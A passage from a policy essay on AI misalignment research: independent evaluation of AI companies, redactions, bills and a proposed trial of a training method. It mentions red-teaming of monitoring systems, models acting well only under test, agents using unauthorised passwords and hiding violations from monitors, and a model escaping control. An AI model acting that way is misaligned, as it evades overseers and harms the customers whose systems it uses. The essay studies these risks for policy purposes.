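Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that invited them in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given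 METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

The objection about authority is hard to answer, because only a law or a binding contract could remove the company's power to end the arrangement. The concern about social ties is also reasonable, but METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that AI would automate its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but argues that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR has also looked for weaknesses in companies' systems for monitoring their AI agents. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both found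 new vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a second report on the same day, about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for misalignment because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct faults in each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the report for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, and they took no payment.

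METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

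Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it is even a safety argument, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors do it too. But outsiders could not tell if the company gave the same reason to hide evidence that embarrassed it.

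METR still had protections that the Bureau of Mines gave up in 1924, when it let the Ethyl Corporation approve its papers on leaded petrol. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

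The Health Effects Institute handled confidential data better because it gave a second team access to the air pollution records, so the public did not have to rely on one group's interpretation. A second opinion would be especially useful at Anthropic because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the misalignment risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write as they work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably the nearest thing to an industry-wide study of misalignment, because the same evaluators examined four competing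 developers. However, it covered only one month, and the companies took part by choice.

### Panels that review the evidence

Two international bodies review AI research but commission none. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations.

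The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year. Their summaries are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

No single company or government can easily control either body, because so many countries help choose the reviewers. But the reviewers depend on what others have made available. Unless Anthropic shows them the evidence it removed from METR's report, they will know no more about it than any other reader.

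### Is any of this a risk research program?

This simplified table lists the main holder of each power. "Mostly open" means researchers can do much of the work without a company's permission.

| Research | Pays | Appoints | Sets the question | Controls access | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government | Government | AISI and ministers | AI companies | AISI |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | AISI | Researchers and AISI | Mostly open | Mainly researchers |
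| Safeguarded AI | Government | ARIA | ARIA | Mostly open | Researchers and ARIA |
| CAISSI | Government | Commerce Department | Government | AI companies | Government |
| Science advisers' study | Government | President | Super Intelligence Force | AI companies, for unpublished data | White House |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | METR | METR, within agreed access | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |

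None of these is a risk research program with a set question about misalignment and a duty to report to decision-makers. AISI comes closest, with public money, skilled staff and important published findings on misalignment. But misalignment is only one of its subjects, and ministers have not promised to make any particular decision once it reports. METR asks narrower questions and has seen more of at least one company's internal evidence, but it has no public mandate and relies on companies' permission.

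Lack of money is not the main obstacle, at least in Britain. The GM crop trials cost about £6 million, less than half of what the Alignment Project has raised, even after adjusting for inflation. The trials decided policy on beet and spring rape because the scientists had one question to answer, the companies had agreed to wait, and ministers had a decision to make when the results came in.

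## Should rules on AI wait for the research?

Seed companies kept their GM crops off the British market during the trials, but AI companies sell their models while researchers study them. Waiting for research on AI therefore means letting its use and development continue, with no date set for an answer.

### The case for research first

Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. By this he means the danger AI adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. In his view, existing law already covers AI as it covers other software, and some past alarms look false. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with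 little effect on security. Others feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 presidential election, but Casado saw no meaningful example.

Casado's firm gains from light regulation, but that doesn't make the examples wrong. The later Mythos 5 incident weakens Casado's argument more than this conflict of interest does. It is evidence of the marginal risk that Casado called hypothetical, because older software attacked strangers only if somebody had written or directed it to.

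In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes a cycle in which researchers identify risks, regulators turn the findings into rules, and governments then pay for research on what remains unclear. He models it on car safety, where engineers use accident reports to design crash tests, regulators tighten the standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. Frazier thinks no single country has enough money, data and expertise to do this for AI. He prefers an international panel to a shared laboratory, and wants the panel to review evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

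Two such panels now exist, but neither commissions research. The car example is also weaker support for waiting than Frazier suggests. Crash research began only after the dangers of cars were obvious, and it depends on accident reports, some of which regulators require. Crash testers can buy any car they want to test, whereas AI researchers need a company's permission to see its most capable internal models.

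### What the available evidence leaves out

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that a high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

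A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Casper and colleagues describe another bias that starts with lawyers, who often advise companies not to put dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company with no duty to record risks therefore has a reason to keep poor records. A law requiring these records removes that reason, and if courts can compare developers' records, each developer has an incentive to be at least as careful as its competitors. Companies could still write vague documents, so enforcing the law would require officials who know enough to notice.

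### Is tobacco a fair comparison?

Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess who made them. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The three sound alike, but an honest sceptic would use the same words as a paid one. The resemblance is a reason to check who is speaking, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Casper and colleagues also list acid rain among the cases where industry used biased science to cause delay. The record on acid rain is more mixed, since several of the reassuring findings about crops and forests held up.

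Some AI developers publicly warn about their product, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying that theirs was dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but adds that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Chief executives who sincerely fear a technology can still prefer rules that suit their companies.

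Leaded petrol is a closer precedent than tobacco. The Ethyl Corporation had a veto over a government report, which would have been a problem even if its managers had worried about lead. Anthropic has warned about AI risks for years, yet it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tobacco comparison therefore misdescribes what AI developers say, but it is a useful warning about letting a regulated industry control the evidence.

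### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to pass process rules now.

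Their 15 goals for such rules include a government AI institute, registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, the government AI institute.

People who call for evidence-based policy have moved towards this position. In 2024 seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues called its milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. In 2025 the same seventeen and three others declared such interests and made more specific proposals.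 They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Researchers need that protection because a serious test of misuse often requires getting round a model's safeguards, which most companies' terms forbid. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything.

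An invented example shows why disclosure needs less evidence than restriction. Suppose a type of AI has a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of damage, and a restriction that prevents this costs 10. Restricting now would prevent 5 units of damage on average, which is less than it costs. Suppose also that a disclosure law costs 0.5 and, if the danger is real, has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it in time. The government would then restrict in 2.5 per cent of cases, saving a net 90 units each time. The average gain is 0.025 × 90 = 2.25, or 1.75 after subtracting the cost of the law. With these figures, disclosure is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1.1 per cent, while immediate restriction is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance below 1.1 per cent would reject both.

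Some disclosures could help competitors, so what Casper and colleagues say about registering models, that the downside is practically negligible, is too optimistic for disclosure in general. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies would share technical information about AI progress voluntarily, while the law would require them to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents, in some cases only to the government. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require regular confidential reports on the risks of models they use only internally.

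### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which finding will trigger which action. Transformer, an AI newsletter, gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the idea's main proponents. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only with safeguards that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft.

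A sceptic and a worried expert can both accept this rule, because they need to agree only on what to do if the ability appears. The sceptic expects no model to trigger the rule, so it should require little beyond regular testing. The worried expert expects it to apply soon.

Supporters disagree about who should write and enforce the commitments. Some would leave both to companies, while others would have the government write the rules. Transformer prefers a middle course, in which the law makes companies adopt commitments and keep them but doesn't dictate the details. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took this approach. Such a law doesn't depend on knowing in advance which abilities to test, but it lets a company interpret its own threshold. METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold shows how much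 that interpretation can matter. Evaluation awareness is another problem, because if models behave well only when they detect a test, a commitment triggered by bad behaviour in tests may never take effect.

The response also has to be ready before a model crosses the threshold. Transformer describes a scenario in which legislators start only then and take another 24 months. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, they would grow about 11-fold and 28-fold, respectively, over 24 months. Danger may not rise in proportion, but the law would apply to very different systems from the ones that prompted it. Legislation may also take longer than two years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

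### Two American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their argument is that people should not build something that may become smarter than they are and act outside their control. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in Congress. The next month Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The two bills make nearly opposite assumptions about what should happen while evidence is missing:

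| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| While evidence is missing | Advanced development pauses | Development and release continue |
| What would change that | A new federal department sets rules and a review process | A court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who has to make the case | Developers seeking approval | The Commerce Department |
| Who examines the models | The new department | Evaluators whom the developer may pay |

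The Sanders and Casar bill contains both a pause and a permanent ban. The pause resembles an interim rule, although *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives no date by which the department must finish its rules. Researchers could still study existing models in the meantime. The permanent ban covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and any that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second definition could cover a harmless system that was good at many kinds of office work. The summary also names no research finding that would lift the ban, so the ban doesn't depend on research.

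Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a court would give no special weight to the views of the government or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but according to one critic, the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

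Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency and had taken its thresholds from California law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that some AI disasters would be permanent, so the government should block a model first and argue the case afterward.

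Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, but a short block that expires unless a court extends it would address much of that worry. The word "imminent" is harder to defend, because an AI model that hides its aims might not look like an imminent danger until it acts. The government would then be like the stricter regulator in Hagiwara and colleagues' model, unable to act on evidence that fell short of proof. The American ozone law of 1977, by contrast, let officials act on harm they could reasonably anticipate.

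Anthropic has promised to revise parts of the draft, and other proposals have since overtaken it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government would still be involved in release decisions while Congress waited, but without settled rules.

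### Does early regulation lock in mistakes?

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that early attempts at regulation can damage later ones. Advocates have to describe vivid dangers to win support, and they lose credibility if those dangers don't appear when predicted. Leicht thinks this happened with warnings about AI and biological weapons. A rule also burdens companies immediately, while nobody notices a disaster it prevents. Leicht would have built expert government institutes first and delayed the political fight over binding rules until the risks were more tangible.

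Some of the earlier cases support the fear that early rules will be hard to remove. Switzerland's five-year ban on GM crops is now due to last 25 years. Even a rule meant to produce evidence can outlive its usefulness, as Europe's compulsory 90-day rat study of GM crops did. The recombinant DNA rules loosened steadily, but only once they had a procedure for revision.

A weak rule can become as permanent as a strict one. Anthropic's draft would override several state laws on advanced AI and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen it. Institutes without legal duties have also proved fragile, and the American centre stopped publishing. Leicht concedes that the case for patience is weaker if AI risks could rise suddenly.

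### Which rules can wait?

Whether the conditions for waiting are met depends on the kind of rule. It is hard to think of a research result that would make compulsory incident reports or access for researchers a serious mistake, and without these rules outsiders may never get the result. A legislature can also easily repeal them later. A government therefore has little to gain by postponing them.

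It is harder to decide whether restrictions on release should wait for the research. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it when researchers find a fault, so a government can more safely let people use it while the research continues. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it, so a government should want more evidence before a model is released for download.

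Losing control of an AI system much more capable than today's might be irreversible, and research is unlikely to show in time whether present findings will apply to such a system. Both are reasons to restrict building these systems before the research is finished. But delaying them also does irreversible harm if people die of diseases the systems would have helped cure. The father of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many others.

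A short delay may also achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland writes that the group believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, but experiments on AI models cannot show whether China would accept such a deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

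## How should a public research program on misalignment be structured?

A government could pass some AI rules now and still need research to decide when to tighten or loosen others. Several organisations have proposed public bodies that could do this research. Their plans cover budgets and reporting lines in some detail, but include much less on which questions the researchers should answer or how the government would use the results.

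### What the existing proposals would build

The most detailed American plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would expand the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, to between 80 and 150 technical staff, who would test models, study alignment and control, and warn the government about emergencies. The director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks and could call urgent meetings of senior national security officials.

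Fist and colleagues' recommendations, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), would build on the same centre. IFP wants it to have at least 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. The centre could also pay for safety work there, for example by subsidising the computing that a company's alignment team uses. IFP is mainly concerned with AI that automates AI research, so misalignment would be only part of the centre's work.

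The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, proposed a far more ambitious plan in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Companies could do low-risk work freely, but would have to disclose medium-risk work and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres cut off from the internet. The government would also train models more powerful than companies could afford, to see dangerous behaviour years early.

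In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan within days. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

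| Proposal | Money | Access to models | Powers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Voluntary, with compulsory access to be considered | Warnings and advice | President, National Security Council and Congress |
| IFP | At least $84 million a year | Government staff inside companies | Advice, guidelines and research contracts | A senior White House or cabinet official |
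| FAI | Several billion dollars | Compulsory | Control over the riskiest training | Energy Department or another civilian agency |
| Hassabis | Industry | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release, and later a condition of release | Testing before release | A federal agency |

None of these plans both gives researchers a fixed question and commits the government to act on the answer. FAI hoped its experiments might provide a solid reason to shut down dangerous development, but did not say which result would be enough. The Federation's centre comes closest to a research program, because it would study alignment for an initial term of five years, and Congress's auditor would review it after three.

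### A few questions, with the answers agreed in advance

The law that creates the program should name three to five questions that researchers can answer within about a year. Britain's crop trials had one clear hypothesis, whereas the power-line program had no agreed way to judge the risk. Schmidt Sciences' agenda contains several suitable questions, such as whether a test predicts what a model will do in ordinary use, and which signals during training give early warning of later misbehaviour. For now, the law should not include the question of whether people could control a system far more capable than today's, because no affordable study can answer it.

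A program with a short list of questions can miss something important, as the acid rain program did when it largely overlooked health. A misalignment program could reserve perhaps a fifth of its money for questions that outsiders propose, though past programs don't show what the right share would be. A larger reserve makes it more likely that somebody will notice a neglected danger, but it leaves less money for the large samples that the main questions need.

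Opponents should then agree on what each possible result would mean, as Latham and Erez did and the bisphenol A scientists mostly did not. These opponents should include AI developers, independent researchers who fear misalignment and others who doubt it is serious. As with if-then commitments, they don't have to agree on the chance of catastrophe, only on which results would justify tightening or loosening a particular rule.

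Someone has to bring these people together. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could negotiate the program's questions and terms, though it would not be equipped to run experiments. The negotiations would need a deadline, because otherwise anyone who disliked the program could stop it by refusing to agree. After the deadline, a neutral referee could set the remaining terms and publish each side's objections.

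### Access that companies cannot withdraw

Limited access weakened both the EPA's fracturing study and AISI's investigation of Mythos 5. A misalignment program would need access to developers' models, including those they use only internally, training records, and reports of incidents in real use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the White House study whether the centre needs subpoena power or compulsory access to models. Such a study may be enough for a body that mostly gives advice, but a research program could lose its main experiment if one company refused to take part.

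Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, instead suggests that companies supply models and computing credits to a public research consortium in return for early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially. This would probably work for research that companies want, such as work on better security, but a company would have little reason to join a study that might embarrass it.

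The law should therefore require access, and a contract should set the details. The Health Effects Institute's data agreement is a good precedent because it fixed everyone's rights before the reanalysis began. Nguyen and colleagues would also put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

Researchers also need a secure place to work. The Federation wants a government facility that could resist attacks by foreign states. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for evaluations, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

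If researchers work inside the companies instead, the models can stay where they are, but the researchers have to rely more on company equipment. The evidence doesn't favour either arrangement. A stolen model might be impossible to recover, while a company that runs the equipment could distort a result. The program could start inside the companies, using its own measuring software, and build a separate facility only for studies that need one.

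### Money and political independence

Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, so a five-year authorisation doesn't guarantee five years of funding. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the Commerce Department's centre into law and authorise its budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money.

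A government could instead commit the whole sum at the start, or impose a levy on large AI developers at a rate fixed by law. Developers could not withhold the levy after an unwelcome finding, and an administration would need new legislation to abolish it. The public may still distrust industry money. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators to clients of credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in their ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what counts as safe.

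Other proposals would separate the payer from the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have a federal clearinghouse assign accredited auditors, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. One weakness of this plan is that the clearinghouse's fees would be optional. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* favours a pooled fund under independent management, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. A similar separation worked for Britain's mobile phone program.

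A budget of $100 million a year is within the range of the American proposals. Over five years it would total $500 million, about as much as the acid rain program spent in ten years, without adjusting for inflation.

The program should not belong to a department that promotes AI, because the Atomic Energy Commission had trouble convincing critics that it could both promote reactors and judge their safety. The Federation and IFP would still keep the centre in the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. IFP favours this because the department also has the government's experts on chips and export controls.

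The Federation's proposed direct line to the President carries the same risk that critics see in CAISSI's informal reports to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Federation's clearinghouse memo adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

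An American program might therefore be safer as a non-profit like the Health Effects Institute, with fixed terms for its board and a law requiring the government to respond to its reports. It would probably have less influence over officials and less access to secret intelligence than a government agency. Past cases don't settle which arrangement is better, since the NIH succeeded with recombinant DNA as a government agency.

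### Publication, interim rules and an end date

The program should publish every finished study by a fixed date and remove only details that would help someone attack a system, steal a model or build a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warn that secrecy on national security grounds tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

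Developers could ask for redactions, but a panel with security clearance and no ties to them should decide which to allow. A second research team should then examine the full evidence, as one did for the air pollution studies, and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

The Federation's plan for annual reports to Congress is too slow when developers replace their models within months. Quarterly reports would match the pace at which the NIH eventually revised its DNA rules. Quick reports will contain more mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues sensibly want any new standards body to describe its early results as provisional.

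While the research runs, an interim rule should limit the activity under study, and the law should state which results would tighten or loosen it. The law should also say what happens if researchers find no answer, because this affects who wants them to succeed. If developers may do as they like until someone proves a danger, they gain from every delay. If a restriction stays until the research is finished, developers have a reason to hand over their records quickly, as Britain's seed companies had a reason to cooperate with the crop trials, but people who want the restriction to be permanent gain from delay. If one side causes a missed deadline, the referee could move the rule one step in the other side's favor, though the two sides would probably argue about who was to blame.

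Each question should have its own end date, and the whole program should close after five years unless the legislature renews it. Otherwise the program could continue by habit, as the Swiss moratorium on GM crops has. But good scientists may leave as the end approaches. As a compromise, the Federation proposes making the core work permanent after the first five years.

### Testing one training method in real use

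Suppose AI agents working on customers' computer systems sometimes attempt serious unauthorised actions, such as using a password nobody gave them. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about the cause, a developer could reduce these actions by not rewarding a model in training when it completes a task by a forbidden route. The hypothesis is that this change at least halves the rate of these actions in real use. The rates, predictions and rules in this example are invented.

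A developer would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the usual rewards and one with the changed rewards. Customers who agreed to take part would receive one copy at random, without knowing which. They would use it for their ordinary work, so the model would have no artificial test to recognise. Monitoring software would try to block serious violations before they took effect, and researchers would count the attempted violations.

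The number of tasks needed depends on how rare violations are. Let p be the violation rate for the ordinary copy and q the rate for the changed one. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 10.5(p + q)/(p − q)² tasks for each copy. If the change halves the rate, then q = p/2 and this is 63/p. If the ordinary copy commits one violation in 10,000 tasks, that is about 630,000 tasks for each copy.

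That figure is too low for a real trial. Tasks from the same customer resemble one another, so two of them may provide only as much evidence as one independent task. The monitoring software might also detect only 80 per cent of violations. Together, these two problems would raise the requirement to 630,000 × 2/0.8, or about 1.6 million tasks per copy.

Even then, the two copies might differ because of luck in training. Researchers could reduce this risk by using six pairs, two at each of three developers. If the change had no effect, the chance that the changed copy would do better in all six pairs is 1 in 64. The whole trial would need about 19 million tasks, far fewer than the 481 million records Anthropic searched after its security incidents. If the software wrongly flagged one task in a thousand and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each false alarm, the review would take just over 3,000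 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

The trial would not work for extremely rare violations. Anthropic's search found about one very serious incident in 120 million records. At that rate, each copy would have to complete about 7.6 billion tasks, nearly as many as there were mice in Weinberg's imagined radiation experiment. Researchers would have to study less serious violations and argue about whether the results applied to the worst ones.

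The program would need legal power to make the three developers train the copies for the trial. It would also need the training records, to confirm that only the rewards differed, and the activity logs from customers' own systems. The logs are especially important because the changed rewards might teach a model to hide its violations. If a model hid half of its violations, the monitoring software could show the same improvement as if the model had stopped committing that half. The customers' independent logs would reveal some of the hidden violations.

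Reviewers could also slip known violations into the records to see how many the software catches, as physicists tested their gravitational-wave detectors with known pulses. This test would not cover kinds of violations that nobody had thought of.

Both camps would register their predictions before training began. The developers might expect violations to fall by 70 per cent both in real use and in a separate set of laboratory tests. The researchers who fear misalignment might expect the same fall in the tests but a fall of only 20 per cent in real use. The two camps would then agree on the consequences. Under the interim rule in this example, a person must approve any change an agent makes to a system outside its task.

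| Result | What it would show | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violations fall by at least half in use | The change works well on these models | Agents trained this way no longer need approval for reversible actions |
| They fall by between a fifth and a half in use | The change helps, but not enough | Developers must adopt it, and approvals stay |
| They fall in tests, but by less than a fifth in use | The tests overstate the benefit | Approvals stay, and developers can't use these tests to justify looser rules |
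| They fall by less than a fifth in both | The rewards were not the main cause | Approvals stay, and researchers test another explanation |
| They rise, or the changed copies hide more of them | The change is harmful | Developers must stop using it, and approvals cover more actions |
| There are too few violations to tell | The question remains open | Approvals last six more months, then end unless the legislature renews them |

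If the true reduction were exactly 50 per cent in every pair, the combined 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 40 to 58 per cent. The trial could therefore distinguish a 50 per cent reduction from a 20 per cent reduction, but not a 45 per cent reduction from a 55 per cent one. Both camps would have to accept beforehand that a result close to a boundary might fall on either side by chance.

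### Objections to such a program

Even a six-month trial would probably report on models that developers had already replaced, so researchers can keep the same plan and test each new model with it. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments this way, and within about three months it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. A series of AI trials would show whether a training method keeps working as models become more capable. The series would be less useful if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the ones before it.

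Developers would also train the copies, run the computers and employ many of the experts. SiliconANGLE reports that private companies would likewise provide most of the equipment and technical talent for Hassabis's proposed standards body. A government can't quickly avoid depending on developers. The Federation's plan, for example, would start building a secure facility only after about a year. In the meantime, public researchers could still choose the tasks, assign the customers at random and keep their own copies of the logs.

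Staff are harder to replace than equipment. Kraprayoon suggests a public fellowship for young researchers, costing about $40 million a year, and Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships tied to public service, with rules on conflicts of interest. IFP proposes subsidising companies' safety teams, but officials may hesitate to criticise research they have paid for.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Training chatbots to follow instructions made them safer in some ways, but it also made them much more useful and popular. An agent that respected its permissions would attract more customers, who might then give it more power. The danger is greatest in FAI's plan to train unusually powerful models, which FAI admits could produce the superintelligence people fear. A program could give priority to measuring failures, which usually does less to help developers build stronger models than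 inventing new training methods does, but it would then produce fewer remedies. It could also withhold technical details, but that conflicts with publishing by default, so the outside redaction panel would have to decide case by case whether to withhold them.

A hostile government could still abolish or redirect a national program, whatever its legal form. One way to guard against this is to share the program among countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing and possibly an international oversight body. OpenAI supports a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory modelled on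 CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. Member countries would control it, with guidance from two independent boards of experts.

CERN is an imperfect model for misalignment research. As Chatham House points out, its members pooled their money to build equipment too large for any single country to manage. The trial described above needs legal access to companies more than large equipment, and the leading American developers would still be subject mainly to American law. A shared program would be harder for one government to stop but would take longer to set up. Two countries could instead run the same trial separately and publish their own results, so that neither government could suppress the findings alone.

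Finally, politicians may use research as an excuse to delay regulation. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It favours a treaty with firm limits, followed by a body to verify compliance, and cites the Montreal Protocol as one precedent. But the Montreal Protocol supports the case for research as well as for early limits, because later findings helped persuade governments to tighten it.

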